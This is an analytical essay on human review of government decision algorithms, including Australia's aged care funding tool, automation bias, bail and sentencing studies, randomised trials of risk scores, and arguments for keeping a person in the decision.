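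A limited override would address much of the government's concern. The department could let assessors move a result by one level if they give written reasons, have clinicians check a random sample, and look into any assessor who changes far more results than others with similar clients. Anderson's broader proposal would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The "best interests" ground is hard to limit, because almost anyone is better off with more funding. Clinical inappropriateness is a narrower test that a second clinician can check.

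### The government's response and the new review route

The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides without committing to act on it, and pointed to an existing escalation process for complex cases. Ministers conceded that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right" and announced an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. The department had already published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

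Reports disagree about when the government announced a new way to challenge a result. UA.News, summarising *The Guardian*, gives July, SocialMag gives 16 October, and EconoTimes reports that a review route will start in January 2027. These dates are consistent if there are two measures. In July the government announced the escalation process, under which assessors can refer a complex case to the department. Liao explains that they can change the information that goes into the tool, but the algorithm still sets the funding. On 16 October the government announced a separate review for exceptional circumstances, expected to begin in January 2027. Head Topics describes the October measure as already established, probably because the two are easy to confuse.

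The escalation process fails the authority condition because nobody in it can replace the level. The January route will meet that condition only if the reviewer can set a different level instead of just correcting the answers. Even then, the review will happen after the decision and only in exceptional cases.

In an interim report in November 2026, a Senate committee urged the government to change the law so that clinicians can override the algorithms earlier, at the point of assessment. A bill that Ruston introduced would do this and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm got their level wrong. The committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027.

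## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

If Australia lets clinicians override its aged care algorithm, they will correct some wrong results and change some right ones, as every reviewer with real power to override a system does. A decent system is right far more often than it is wrong, so reviewers who are fairly good at spotting errors can still introduce more errors than they correct.

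### When review lowers the error rate

Take a decision with two possible answers, such as whether to pay a claim. Suppose the system gets a share e of cases wrong, and reviewers overturn a share r of its wrong outputs and a share s of its right ones. The errors left after review are the wrong outputs that reviewers let through plus the right ones they overturned:

final error rate = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)s

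This is lower than e only if:

r ÷ s > (1 − e) ÷ e

Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers overturn 30 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones. They correct 300 of the 1,000 errors but spoil 450 of the 9,000 right decisions, so errors rise to 1,150. These reviewers were six times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, but they needed to be more than nine times as likely. The same reviewers would have these effects on better and worse systems:

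| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors after review | r ÷ s must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,000 | 900 | 350 | 2,450 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 450 | 1,150 | 9 |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 490 | 630 | 49 |

Human reviewers improve the poor system's results but triple the good system's errors. If an agency upgrades its software but keeps the same method of review, that review may therefore start to do harm.

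Managers can't see this from the override rate. In the 10 per cent example, reviewers overturned 750 outputs, or 7.5 per cent. Another team might have the same override rate but overturn only wrong outputs, which would cut errors from 1,000 to 250.

Having reviewers work harder is not enough either. Suppose a reviewer decides every claim without using the system's output and gets 90 per cent right, whether or not the system erred. This reviewer overturns 90 per cent of the system's wrong outputs and 10 per cent of its right ones, a ratio of nine, so a system with a 10 per cent error rate gets no better or worse. In general, reviewers who always impose their own view help only if they are more accurate than the system. Less accurate reviewers have to know when to trust the system if they are to improve on its results. Green, citing Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", points out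 that agencies usually adopt a system because it outperforms their staff in some respect, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. Suppose reviewers look only at refusals, 10 per cent of which are wrong, and a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Reviewers then need a ratio above three instead of nine, and the team with a ratio of six does more good than harm even though it raises the number of errors. The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, as with Australia's eight funding levels, because a reviewer can replace one wrong level with another.

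### Accepting outputs that are wrong

Green's first criticism of human oversight, based on a reading of the research, is that people accept many wrong outputs and overturn many right ones, so r is low and s is high.

Automation bias can keep reviewers from catching the system's errors. Green cites experiments from as far back as 1999 that distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when a reviewer confirms an overpayment despite a payslip in the file that disproves it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. If an agency has its reviewers check only flagged claims, they will make errors of omission whenever the system fails to flag a claim that needs attention.

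Fussey and Murray, whom Green cites, studied live facial recognition used by police in London, for example, and found that officers judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Suppose 20 of 100 matches are right and officers accept 60. Even if they accept all 20 right ones, they also accept 40 of the 80 wrong ones. This review helps by the condition above, because rejecting the other 40 wrong matches halves the system's errors. But it is still a poor safeguard for the 40 people whom the police may stop because of a false match.

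The first known American arrest caused by a faulty face match happened in Detroit, where police relied solely on a match that was clearly wrong. The city's police chief later said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, a detective who rejected every match would have been right far more often than one who accepted every match. Green thinks that when a system needs this many overrides, the agency should fix it or stop using it.

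Automation bias may also grow with use. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which people tended to rely more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures, so the effect could be small. If it is large, a two-week pilot will overstate how vigilant reviewers will be after a year.

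People can have sensible reasons to defer, too. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that judges suffer less for a mistake if the algorithm made it too. Better training wouldn't change that incentive. A caseworker who expects blame for wrongly clearing a flagged claim, but not for wrongly confirming it, has a similar reason to accept the flag.

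Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that it does not suggest judges over-rely on them. Judges often override the recommendations, and a study by Stevenson and Doleac, cited in the review, found that the scores' influence on judges declined over time. This is good evidence against assuming that automation bias is inevitable. But it may reveal little about benefits offices, since judges are used to rejecting advice, while most caseworkers have a manager and a weekly target.

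### Overturning outputs that are right

Frequent overrides are reassuring only if they improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

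A judge might override the algorithm only because she thinks the city detains too many people, which is a difference in values and not a mistake. To account for such differences, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 70 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates or arrests for new crimes) there would have been if the 70 with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

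On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent, only about six of the 62 judges studied, did better than the algorithm.

Weaker and better judges used the information in the algorithm similarly and overrode it at similar rates, but they used their other information differently. Weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also overreacted to hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. They became less likely to release other people, by about 12 percentage points at the lowest point in NBER's graph, while the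 better judges showed no such reaction.

Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded information alone, to separate knowledge from noise. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they noticed something useful outside the records. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, so what they added was mostly noise. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, found a similar result in other bail data, where a model trained only to imitate judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did.

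These results support Green's criticism of the average reviewer, but they also show that human review can work. An agency might let only its best reviewers override the system, though it would struggle to pick them in advance. The stronger and weaker judges had similar experience, demographics and politics, and the one notable difference was that the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The agency would have to judge reviewers by their past overrides, and with a few dozen each, it could easily mistake luck for skill.

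Overrides can introduce bias as well as noise. In Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing in Virginia, judges who departed from the algorithm's advice were more lenient towards some groups, including some defined by age and employment, but gave Black defendants longer sentences. Green cites several other studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

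Bail is an unusually clear test because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which is what the algorithm predicts. In an asylum or disability case, an official who overrides an algorithm may be applying a legal rule that the algorithm doesn't include. It would be unfair to count that override as an error because the algorithm was good at predicting something else.

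### The child-protection hotline

The most favourable field evidence comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. Green cites a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues as an exception to the general pattern, because staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova explain that an implementation glitch sometimes made the tool show call workers a wrong estimate of a family's risk. This let the researchers compare staff decisions when the displayed score was right with their decisions when it was wrong. Staff decisions aligned more closely with the tool after its launch, so staff were paying attention to it, but they followed it less often when the score was wrong.

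This is better evidence than an experiment with volunteers, because the staff were doing their ordinary work and didn't know that anyone would later study the fault. It shows that r was higher than s, but not that r was high enough to reduce errors. If staff had overturned 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and 20 per cent of right ones, for example, they would have reduced errors only if the tool was wrong more than a third of the time.

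Call workers may also have had an advantage that many reviewers lack. They handle the report itself, so they know things about a family that didn't come from the score. The London officers had to judge a match the software had already proposed, and an asylum caseworker who reads only an AI summary has even less information to judge by.

### Explanations, training and deciding first

Agencies have tried to help reviewers catch more errors, with mixed results. The most common idea is to have the system explain its output. In the studies Green reviews, explanations did not help people make better use of algorithmic predictions, and some led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, people's trust rose even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another, making the model's workings visible reduced people's ability to notice its mistakes.

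An explanation is more likely to help if checking it is easier than redoing the task. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that found explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when checking was easier in this way and people had a real incentive to do it. A benefits reviewer can verify "declared income differs from the March payslip, page 12" in a minute. A chart of 15 weighted factors might take longer to understand than the benefits claim itself, so a busy reviewer will probably glance at it and move on.

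According to the research Green cites, training can reduce some aspects of automation bias but not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people have explicit instructions to verify the output. An agency can still teach staff where its system tends to fail, which is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

Better evidence supports having reviewers decide before they see the system's output. Green cites two experimental studies in which prompting people to decide first improved how they worked with an algorithm. A reviewer who has already written "pay" has to notice that the system's output is "refuse" and think about why. The method also records what the reviewer would have done alone, which the agency can use to measure the system's influence. It saves no time on the decision itself, so an agency that bought the system to save time may want to use the method only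 for the most serious cases or for a random sample. It also can't help a reviewer whose first decision relied on an AI summary.

Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, as Allegheny County has done. The rule probably reduces bad overrides, but it may discourage good ones too. The condition depends on the ratio of r to s, so if the rule halves both, review that was harmful remains harmful, though it does less harm. Green lists such rules among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

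There is less evidence about reviewing language models, and some of it concerns how people experience the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee a language model that had graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer where the model seemed weak.

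A benefits agency could likewise direct its reviewers to the claims where errors are most likely. If the system gets 2 per cent of all claims wrong but 20 per cent wrong in a group with irregular earnings, reviewers need a ratio above 49 for claims in general but only above 4 for that group. The agency should still check a random sample of the other claims.

### Comparing people, the system and both

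An agency that wants to know whether review works has to measure joint performance, meaning the quality of the final decisions when people and the system work together, and should compare it with how each performs alone. Suppose caseworkers alone get 8 per cent of claims wrong, the system alone 5 per cent and the two together 6 per cent. The agency could truthfully announce that AI had reduced errors by a quarter, even though its reviewers were making the decisions worse than the system's own. With all three figures, it might still keep the reviewers for other reasons, but it would know that they added one wrong decision per 100 claims.

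Good comparisons of this kind are rare. In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people who received advice were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the algorithm alone. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk assessment in courts found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. Its authors rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

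The most useful model is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. If the case number was even, court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and the recommendation. Otherwise the judge decided without them. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

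The scores had little overall effect. In the first 1,891 cases, judges released 705 of 943 defendants without the scores and 705 of 948 with them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that judges' decisions matched the recommendation about 76 per cent of the time among those who saw it and 70 per cent among those who did not. The advice changed some decisions but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

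### When nobody can observe the right answer

To measure accuracy, the researchers had to know which decisions were wrong. The error is visible if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well if released. Benefits agencies have the same problem with claims they refuse, as do child-protection services with families they don't investigate.

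Random assignment offers a way around this. The two groups in Dane County should contain nearly the same share of defendants who would behave if released. A judge who releases such a defendant is correct, and a judge who sets bail does so needlessly. So if one group has seven more correct releases per 1,000 defendants, it must have about seven fewer needless bail decisions, even though the total in each group is unknown. This assumes that the score affects defendants' behavior only through the judge's decision.

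Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes give these results per 1,000 defendants:

| | Without scores | With scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a new crime | 223.8 | 213.1 | −10.7 |
| Released, no new crime | 523.9 | 530.6 | +6.7 |
| Needless cash bail | Unknown | Unknown | −6.7 |
| All errors | Unknown | Unknown | −17.4 |

An improvement of 17 errors per 1,000 would be worth having, but the trial was too small to establish it. By a simple calculation, chance could move the difference by about 70 per 1,000 in either direction. The researchers would need more than 30,000 defendants in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one, good or bad, is still possible. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their analysis as an illustration based on interim data.

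The system alone is harder to assess because no court let it decide. Its recommendations are known for every case, and so are most outcomes. The missing outcomes are mainly those of defendants whom the system would have released but the judge did not, who made up 9.4 per cent of the group without scores. Researchers can find the system's worst and best possible results by assuming first that all of these defendants would have offended, and then that none would. Even with this uncertainty, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have produced more needless cash bail than the judges did. They found the same for Llama 3, an open language model from 2024 that they tested on the same information, although newer models might do better.

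This seems to contradict Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges were worse than an algorithm, but the two studies made different comparisons. The PSA recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of the defendants in the group without scores, while judges imposed it on 25 per cent. A system that sets bail more often will usually set it unnecessarily in more cases, even if it ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. An agency should make both comparisons so that it can distinguish a bad threshold, like Smart Check's, from a bad ranking.

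Angelova and colleagues also handled the missing outcomes differently. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers could use the change in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everybody with similar scores had been released. This method needs many decision-makers and near-random assignment, but no new experiment. In many benefits offices, experienced staff get the difficult cases, which would invalidate the comparison.

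For some government decisions, an agency can learn more about which ones were wrong by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims or having two experts decide some refused claims afresh. Experts make mistakes and sometimes disagree, so the agency should report how often they disagree. If they disagree on 8 per cent of claims, the agency has little basis for saying that a reviewer with a 5 per cent error rate is worse than one with a 4 per cent rate.

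### What counts as a better decision

A later trial in Utah, which also used the PSA, shows how much the answer can depend on values. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases in four counties. Judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the material the judges had seen, including police officers' accounts of the arrests. They could therefore adjust for differences between defendants that researchers could not observe in earlier studies.

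In Utah, the judges were harsher than the system. Among defendants the system would have released, judges imposed cash bail on about 80 per cent without the scores and about 72 per cent with them. In Dane County, the system's recommendations had been harsher than the judges' decisions. The same scores can therefore push judges toward leniency in one place and harshness in another, depending on the local formula and the judges. A county that adopts the PSA because of results elsewhere doesn't know which effect it will have.

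Whether Utah's judges did better with the scores depends on how much harm one attributes to cash bail. Judges imposed less bail when they had the scores, so the more harm bail is thought to do, the stronger the case for showing judges the scores. Under some weightings of the harms, the data favour neither option. The Dane County results also depend on how errors are weighted. On missed court dates, judges alone did better than the PSA alone if needless bail counted at least 1.63 times as heavily as a wrong release. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35.

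Imai and colleagues also question the usual definition of an error. Suppose two defendants would each be arrested again if released without bail, but bail would prevent only the first one's arrest. A risk score treats the two alike, and the usual measure counts bail as correct for both. It would likewise count a social worker's visit as correct for a family that scores as high-risk, even if the visit wouldn't help. An agency should therefore state how much weight it gives each kind of error, and what its intervention is supposed to change, before it sees the results. Otherwise it can choose the weights that make its system look good.

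### Designing the trial

The agency first has to decide what to randomise. If it randomises cases, as in Dane County, every caseworker sees the system's output for some claims and not others. This makes the two groups of claims very similar, but caseworkers may apply what they learn from the system to claims where they don't see its output. Randomising caseworkers avoids this but requires many more of them. Utah randomised by defendant, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group.

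Reviewers' response to a system's output can also depend on the share of their cases that include one. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges whose response to the score depends on how the trial assigns cases to them. This dependence can change the average effect the trial measures. Someone who sees a score on every file may build it into their routine, when they might have paid it little attention had it appeared on only half. A trial could give some caseworkers the output on a quarter of their claims and others on all of them, and check whether the two groups respond differently.

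Randomisation shows whether the final decisions improve. To find out why, the agency needs to estimate r and s. The Home Office's asylum pilot could not do this because specialists had already removed the faulty summaries. The agency can estimate both by mixing closed claims into reviewers' ordinary work, some with outputs known to be wrong and some with correct ones.

The planted errors should come from the system's own past mistakes where possible. Errors that a tester invents are likely to be more obvious than real ones, and reviewers will catch too many of them. The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. If half of the outputs in a test are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious of all of them, and r and s will both be too high.

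This makes the test fairly large. With 100 planted errors, of which reviewers catch 30, the estimate of r is accurate to within about 9 percentage points. Keeping errors to 2 per cent of the test requires another 4,900 claims with correct outputs, which are also needed to measure s precisely. With a 2 per cent error rate and an r of 30 per cent, review does harm once s exceeds about 0.6 per cent, or roughly 30 of the 4,900. An agency can spread the test over several months. Staff should know that such tests take place, but not which claims are part of them.

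The agency should use the results to improve the process, not to punish reviewers who missed three errors out of five. A reviewer who fears a bad score may start to overturn anything doubtful, which would raise r in the test but make decisions worse in the other 98 per cent of claims. If Spatola is right that reliance builds up with use, the agency also needs to repeat the test after six months or a year, when reviewers have seen thousands of correct outputs and stopped expecting errors.

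## Other reasons for leaving the decision to a person

Even if an agency finds that its reviewers make decisions slightly worse, it could still have good reasons to keep a person in the decision, because a government may owe people more than a low error rate. The four main arguments share a structure: a government owes people something that software can't provide, so a person should decide.

| Argument | What the government owes | Why software supposedly can't provide it |
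|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen circumstances | A decision that fits the person's own case | It applies only what its designers or data anticipated |
| Responsibility | Someone who answers for a wrong decision | Nobody can blame or discipline it |
| A hearing | A chance to persuade whoever decides | It ignores arguments it was not built to consider |
| Respect | Treatment as a person | It doesn't understand what the decision means to anyone |

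Each argument also assumes that the official provides what the software can't. An official who only signs the software's outputs doesn't listen to anyone and notices little, so an argument for human decisions may not support an agency's actual practice.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines justifications of this kind and concludes that none supports a general right to have a person decide. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) finds that the European version of this right, Article 22 of the GDPR, has "failed on all counts", including protecting dignity. Adam-Prassl would instead involve people before, after and above the loop, with legal ways to shape and contest automated decisions.

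### Circumstances that no rule foresaw

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can provide individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. Suppose a benefits agency stops paying anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant missed both because her son was in intensive care. If the system records only attendance, it can't distinguish her from someone who forgot. An official who hears about her son can see that the rule was not meant for her.

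Language models have weakened the claim about software. Smart Check couldn't read a letter, but a language model can read one about a sick child and suggest an exception. Whether the model should have the authority to grant that exception is a separate question. If the law excuses absence for "good cause", someone has to decide what counts, and people disagree about that in ways more data won't resolve. Even Huq thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component.

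Automation can also remove exceptions from a policy before any case arises. Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), warned that agencies would come to prefer policies made of simple questions and answers because these are easy to code. In Massachusetts, for example, technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Programmers also change rules unintentionally when they translate them into code, as they did for Colorado's benefits system. A reviewer who only checks that the software followed its rules can't correct either problem. Calo and Citron, in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), add that expertise and flexibility justify giving agencies power, so an agency that loses them by automating undermines its own authority. They would still let agencies adopt tools that strengthen those qualities.

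Huq replies that the law often makes individual circumstances irrelevant. Under a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, unlike an instruction to drive reasonably, only the driver's speed matters. If a system ignores something relevant, Huq would rather improve its data than correct cases one at a time, because correcting one case leaves the fault in place for everyone else. That makes sense for common circumstances such as maternity leave, but no agency can add a data field for everything that might happen to a family. The mother also needs her money this month, and the agency can pay her and then look for others in her position.

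A more serious difficulty is that officials with discretion can treat similar people differently. Huq describes the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very elementary algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory instead of binding in 2005, differences between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. But the law doesn't always put consistency first. *Consistency in Administrative Law* discusses a British compensation case in which the courts accepted that a lawful assessment doesn't become unlawful because another lawful assessment differs.

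Binns also warns that uneven human judgment can itself be unfair. If the mother gets an exception because she writes a persuasive letter, someone in the same position who writes badly may not. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions under open standards such as "good cause", when officials can learn about people's circumstances without relying on their letters. It does not justify having a person approve every pension calculation.

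### Someone to answer for the decision

When a decision is wrong, the person it harmed deserves an explanation and a remedy, and anyone who was careless should face consequences. Since nobody can hold software responsible, it seems that an official should decide. Green's second criticism of human oversight is that it puts responsibility on the wrong person. Managers choose the system and how officials will use it, but the official who makes the final decision takes the blame. The official's presence also makes a bad system look safe enough to adopt.

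Green's main example is the Detroit police's wrongful arrest of a Black man. All three companies that had produced the face-recognition system blamed its operators. The police chief said on national television that facial recognition had not failed, and blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had already admitted that the system was rarely right. The department's leaders had also introduced it despite local opposition, and although such technology was known to be less accurate on Black faces and Detroit had the largest share of Black residents of any American city.

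The chief was partly right, because a detective who arrests someone on a match alone has not investigated properly, and Green accepts that the officers could have been more thorough. But leaders who give detectives a tool that is nearly always wrong should expect some of them to trust it. Both were responsible, the detective for the arrest and the leadership for the tool. If the only rule is that a person must make the final decision, it is easy to blame the detective alone.

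Green describes a similar evasion in Austria, where the public employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". These examples don't show how often officials take the blame for their managers' choices. Removing the official doesn't necessarily expose the managers either. Robodebt took officials out of most decisions, and it still took a royal commission to establish what had gone wrong.

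Green goes further and argues that even reviewers who caught every error would do harm by making a system harder to oppose. This argument is persuasive if people object to the system's purpose, as many do with mass surveillance. But for software that calculates housing benefit, a working safeguard is a good reason to accept the system.

Responsibility requires a named official who can suspend the system and must answer for it, whether or not that official sees individual cases. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues much the same and adds that responsibility begins with the decision to buy a system.

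### Someone to hear the other side

Hearings are justified partly by accuracy, since the person affected may know something nobody else does. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

Huq thinks such stories mislead, because the people who appeal aren't always those with the best case. Wealthier and better-informed people are more likely to appeal, and some will have no right to what they are asking for. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and that 20 of the people wrongly refused and 100 of those correctly refused appeal. If officials accept 80 per cent of the first group's appeals and 10 per cent of the second's, they correct 16 errors and make 10 new ones. If they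 accept 20 per cent of the second group's, they make 20 new errors, and the total number of errors rises. Huq would spend the money on auditing the system instead.

The result depends on how well officials can tell good appeals from bad ones. This is fairly easy when the dispute is about a faulty record, as in Taylor's case, because documents can often settle it, but much harder when the official has to judge whether someone is telling the truth. An audit can't replace the hearing if only the claimant knows the record is wrong. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, therefore propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to regulation of the system as a whole.

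Even when a hearing takes place, it can fail to catch an error. Citron points out that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right, and that benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result. An expert could explain the system's logic, but American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit, and would probably find an expert too expensive. Citron objects that the benefit extends beyond one hearing. A $40,000 analysis is hard to justify for one claimant who stands to lose $3,000, but if the same fault affects 400 such claimants, they stand to lose $1.2 million in total.

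Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how a hearing can lose its purpose. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would read the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would sign the ruling or revise it. The stated aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The claimant would still speak to a person, but five minutes is not enough for the referee to reread a long transcript and consider whether the claimant was right. The department would also investigate only when the referee disagreed with the tool.

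### Respect for the person

The last argument is that a government treats people as objects when it lets software decide their cases. It draws on Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a related idea of dignity in 2006, when it struck down a provision that allowed the state to shoot down some hijacked planes.

Huq doubts that a human decision is more respectful than an automated one. In a busy welfare office, a stranger may spend a few minutes going through a claimant's failings and may dislike the claimant for bad reasons. Software might be less humiliating. Huq mentions users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged.

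In the British survey described by the Max Planck Society, many participants preferred human caseworkers even if AI were equally fast and accurate, and mentioning a possible appeal changed little. Huq suggests that this preference may be little more than aesthetic and could fade as people get used to machines. Even so, an agency could respect it by letting claimants choose. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) warns against inducing vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off by some calculation. As with opting out of a pilot, claimants have a real choice only if the caseworker is about as quick as the AI.

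The argument is strongest for decisions that blame somebody. Huq borrows an example from philosophy about a laptop whose screen is blue 90 per cent of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue, and so does a friend who is looking at it. Both are probably right, but only the friend would notice if it were another colour. A fraud score is like the owner's belief. If 90 per cent of people with a certain payment pattern cheated, a new claimant with that pattern probably did too, but she would get the same score if she were honest. The score can justify asking for her bank statements, but not finding that she cheated.

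Huq sees only a narrow limit here, because governments mostly use such scores for prediction, and software can also examine individual evidence. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly to justifying automation by pointing to human failings. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out.

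### Wisconsin v. Loomis

Criminal sentencing involves both blame and prediction. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed judges to consider the score, but not as the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community. It also required that the score come with a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

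Green calls this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may inform only decisions they would have reached anyway.

This charge conflates two parts of the judgment. The court found that the score made no difference to Loomis's own sentence. Its rule for other cases was that a score must not be determinative, which could mean either sufficient by itself or making the difference. Suppose a judge weighs the offence, the defendant's record, family support and the risk score, and narrowly chooses probation, but would have chosen prison without the score. On the first reading, the judge has followed the rule even though the score changed the sentence, and there is no contradiction. On the second, the judge has broken the rule and Green is right. The first reading fits better with the court's praise for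 risk scores and its instruction that judges use discretion in weighing them.

Green's practical complaint holds on either reading, because it is very hard to check whether a score was determinative when the main evidence is the judge's own account. In experiments Green cites, seeing a risk assessment led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without realising it. The court's conditions made COMPAS easier to accept without making it more accurate. The list of concerns may not help much, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased, but not by how much, can't tell how far to discount it.

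### Green's alternative

Under Green's proposal to regulate the institution, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. Researchers would run laboratory experiments first with members of the public, which is quick, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring those officials after launch.

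It would then publish its report and wait for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public report and an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a version of the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's comments.

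To decide what role a system should have, Green asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system has passed rigorous tests for the task, is open to inspection, and is reliable enough for what is at stake. The examples in this version of Green's table are illustrative:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | People decide, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit. Example: calculating overpayments with software that sometimes counts earnings twice | People decide alone. Example: removing a child from a family, where the only available model is untested |
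| **More trustworthy system** | The system decides mainly or entirely by itself. Example: confirming that someone has reached pension age | People decide, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit. Example: deciding an asylum claim with a well-tested search tool |

The table is more useful than a rule that always requires a person, because it allows for decisions that should not involve an AI system and decisions that don't need a human reviewer. But people may disagree about where a decision belongs in the table. For example, Australia's government treats the level of aged care funding as a calculation, while many assessors think it needs clinical judgment.

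Green also puts the burden of proof on the new system, not on the officials already making the decisions. This is a sensible precaution because software can repeat a mistake thousands of times. But it can also protect a bad process, such as Amsterdam's, where biased caseworkers never had to prove that they were fair.

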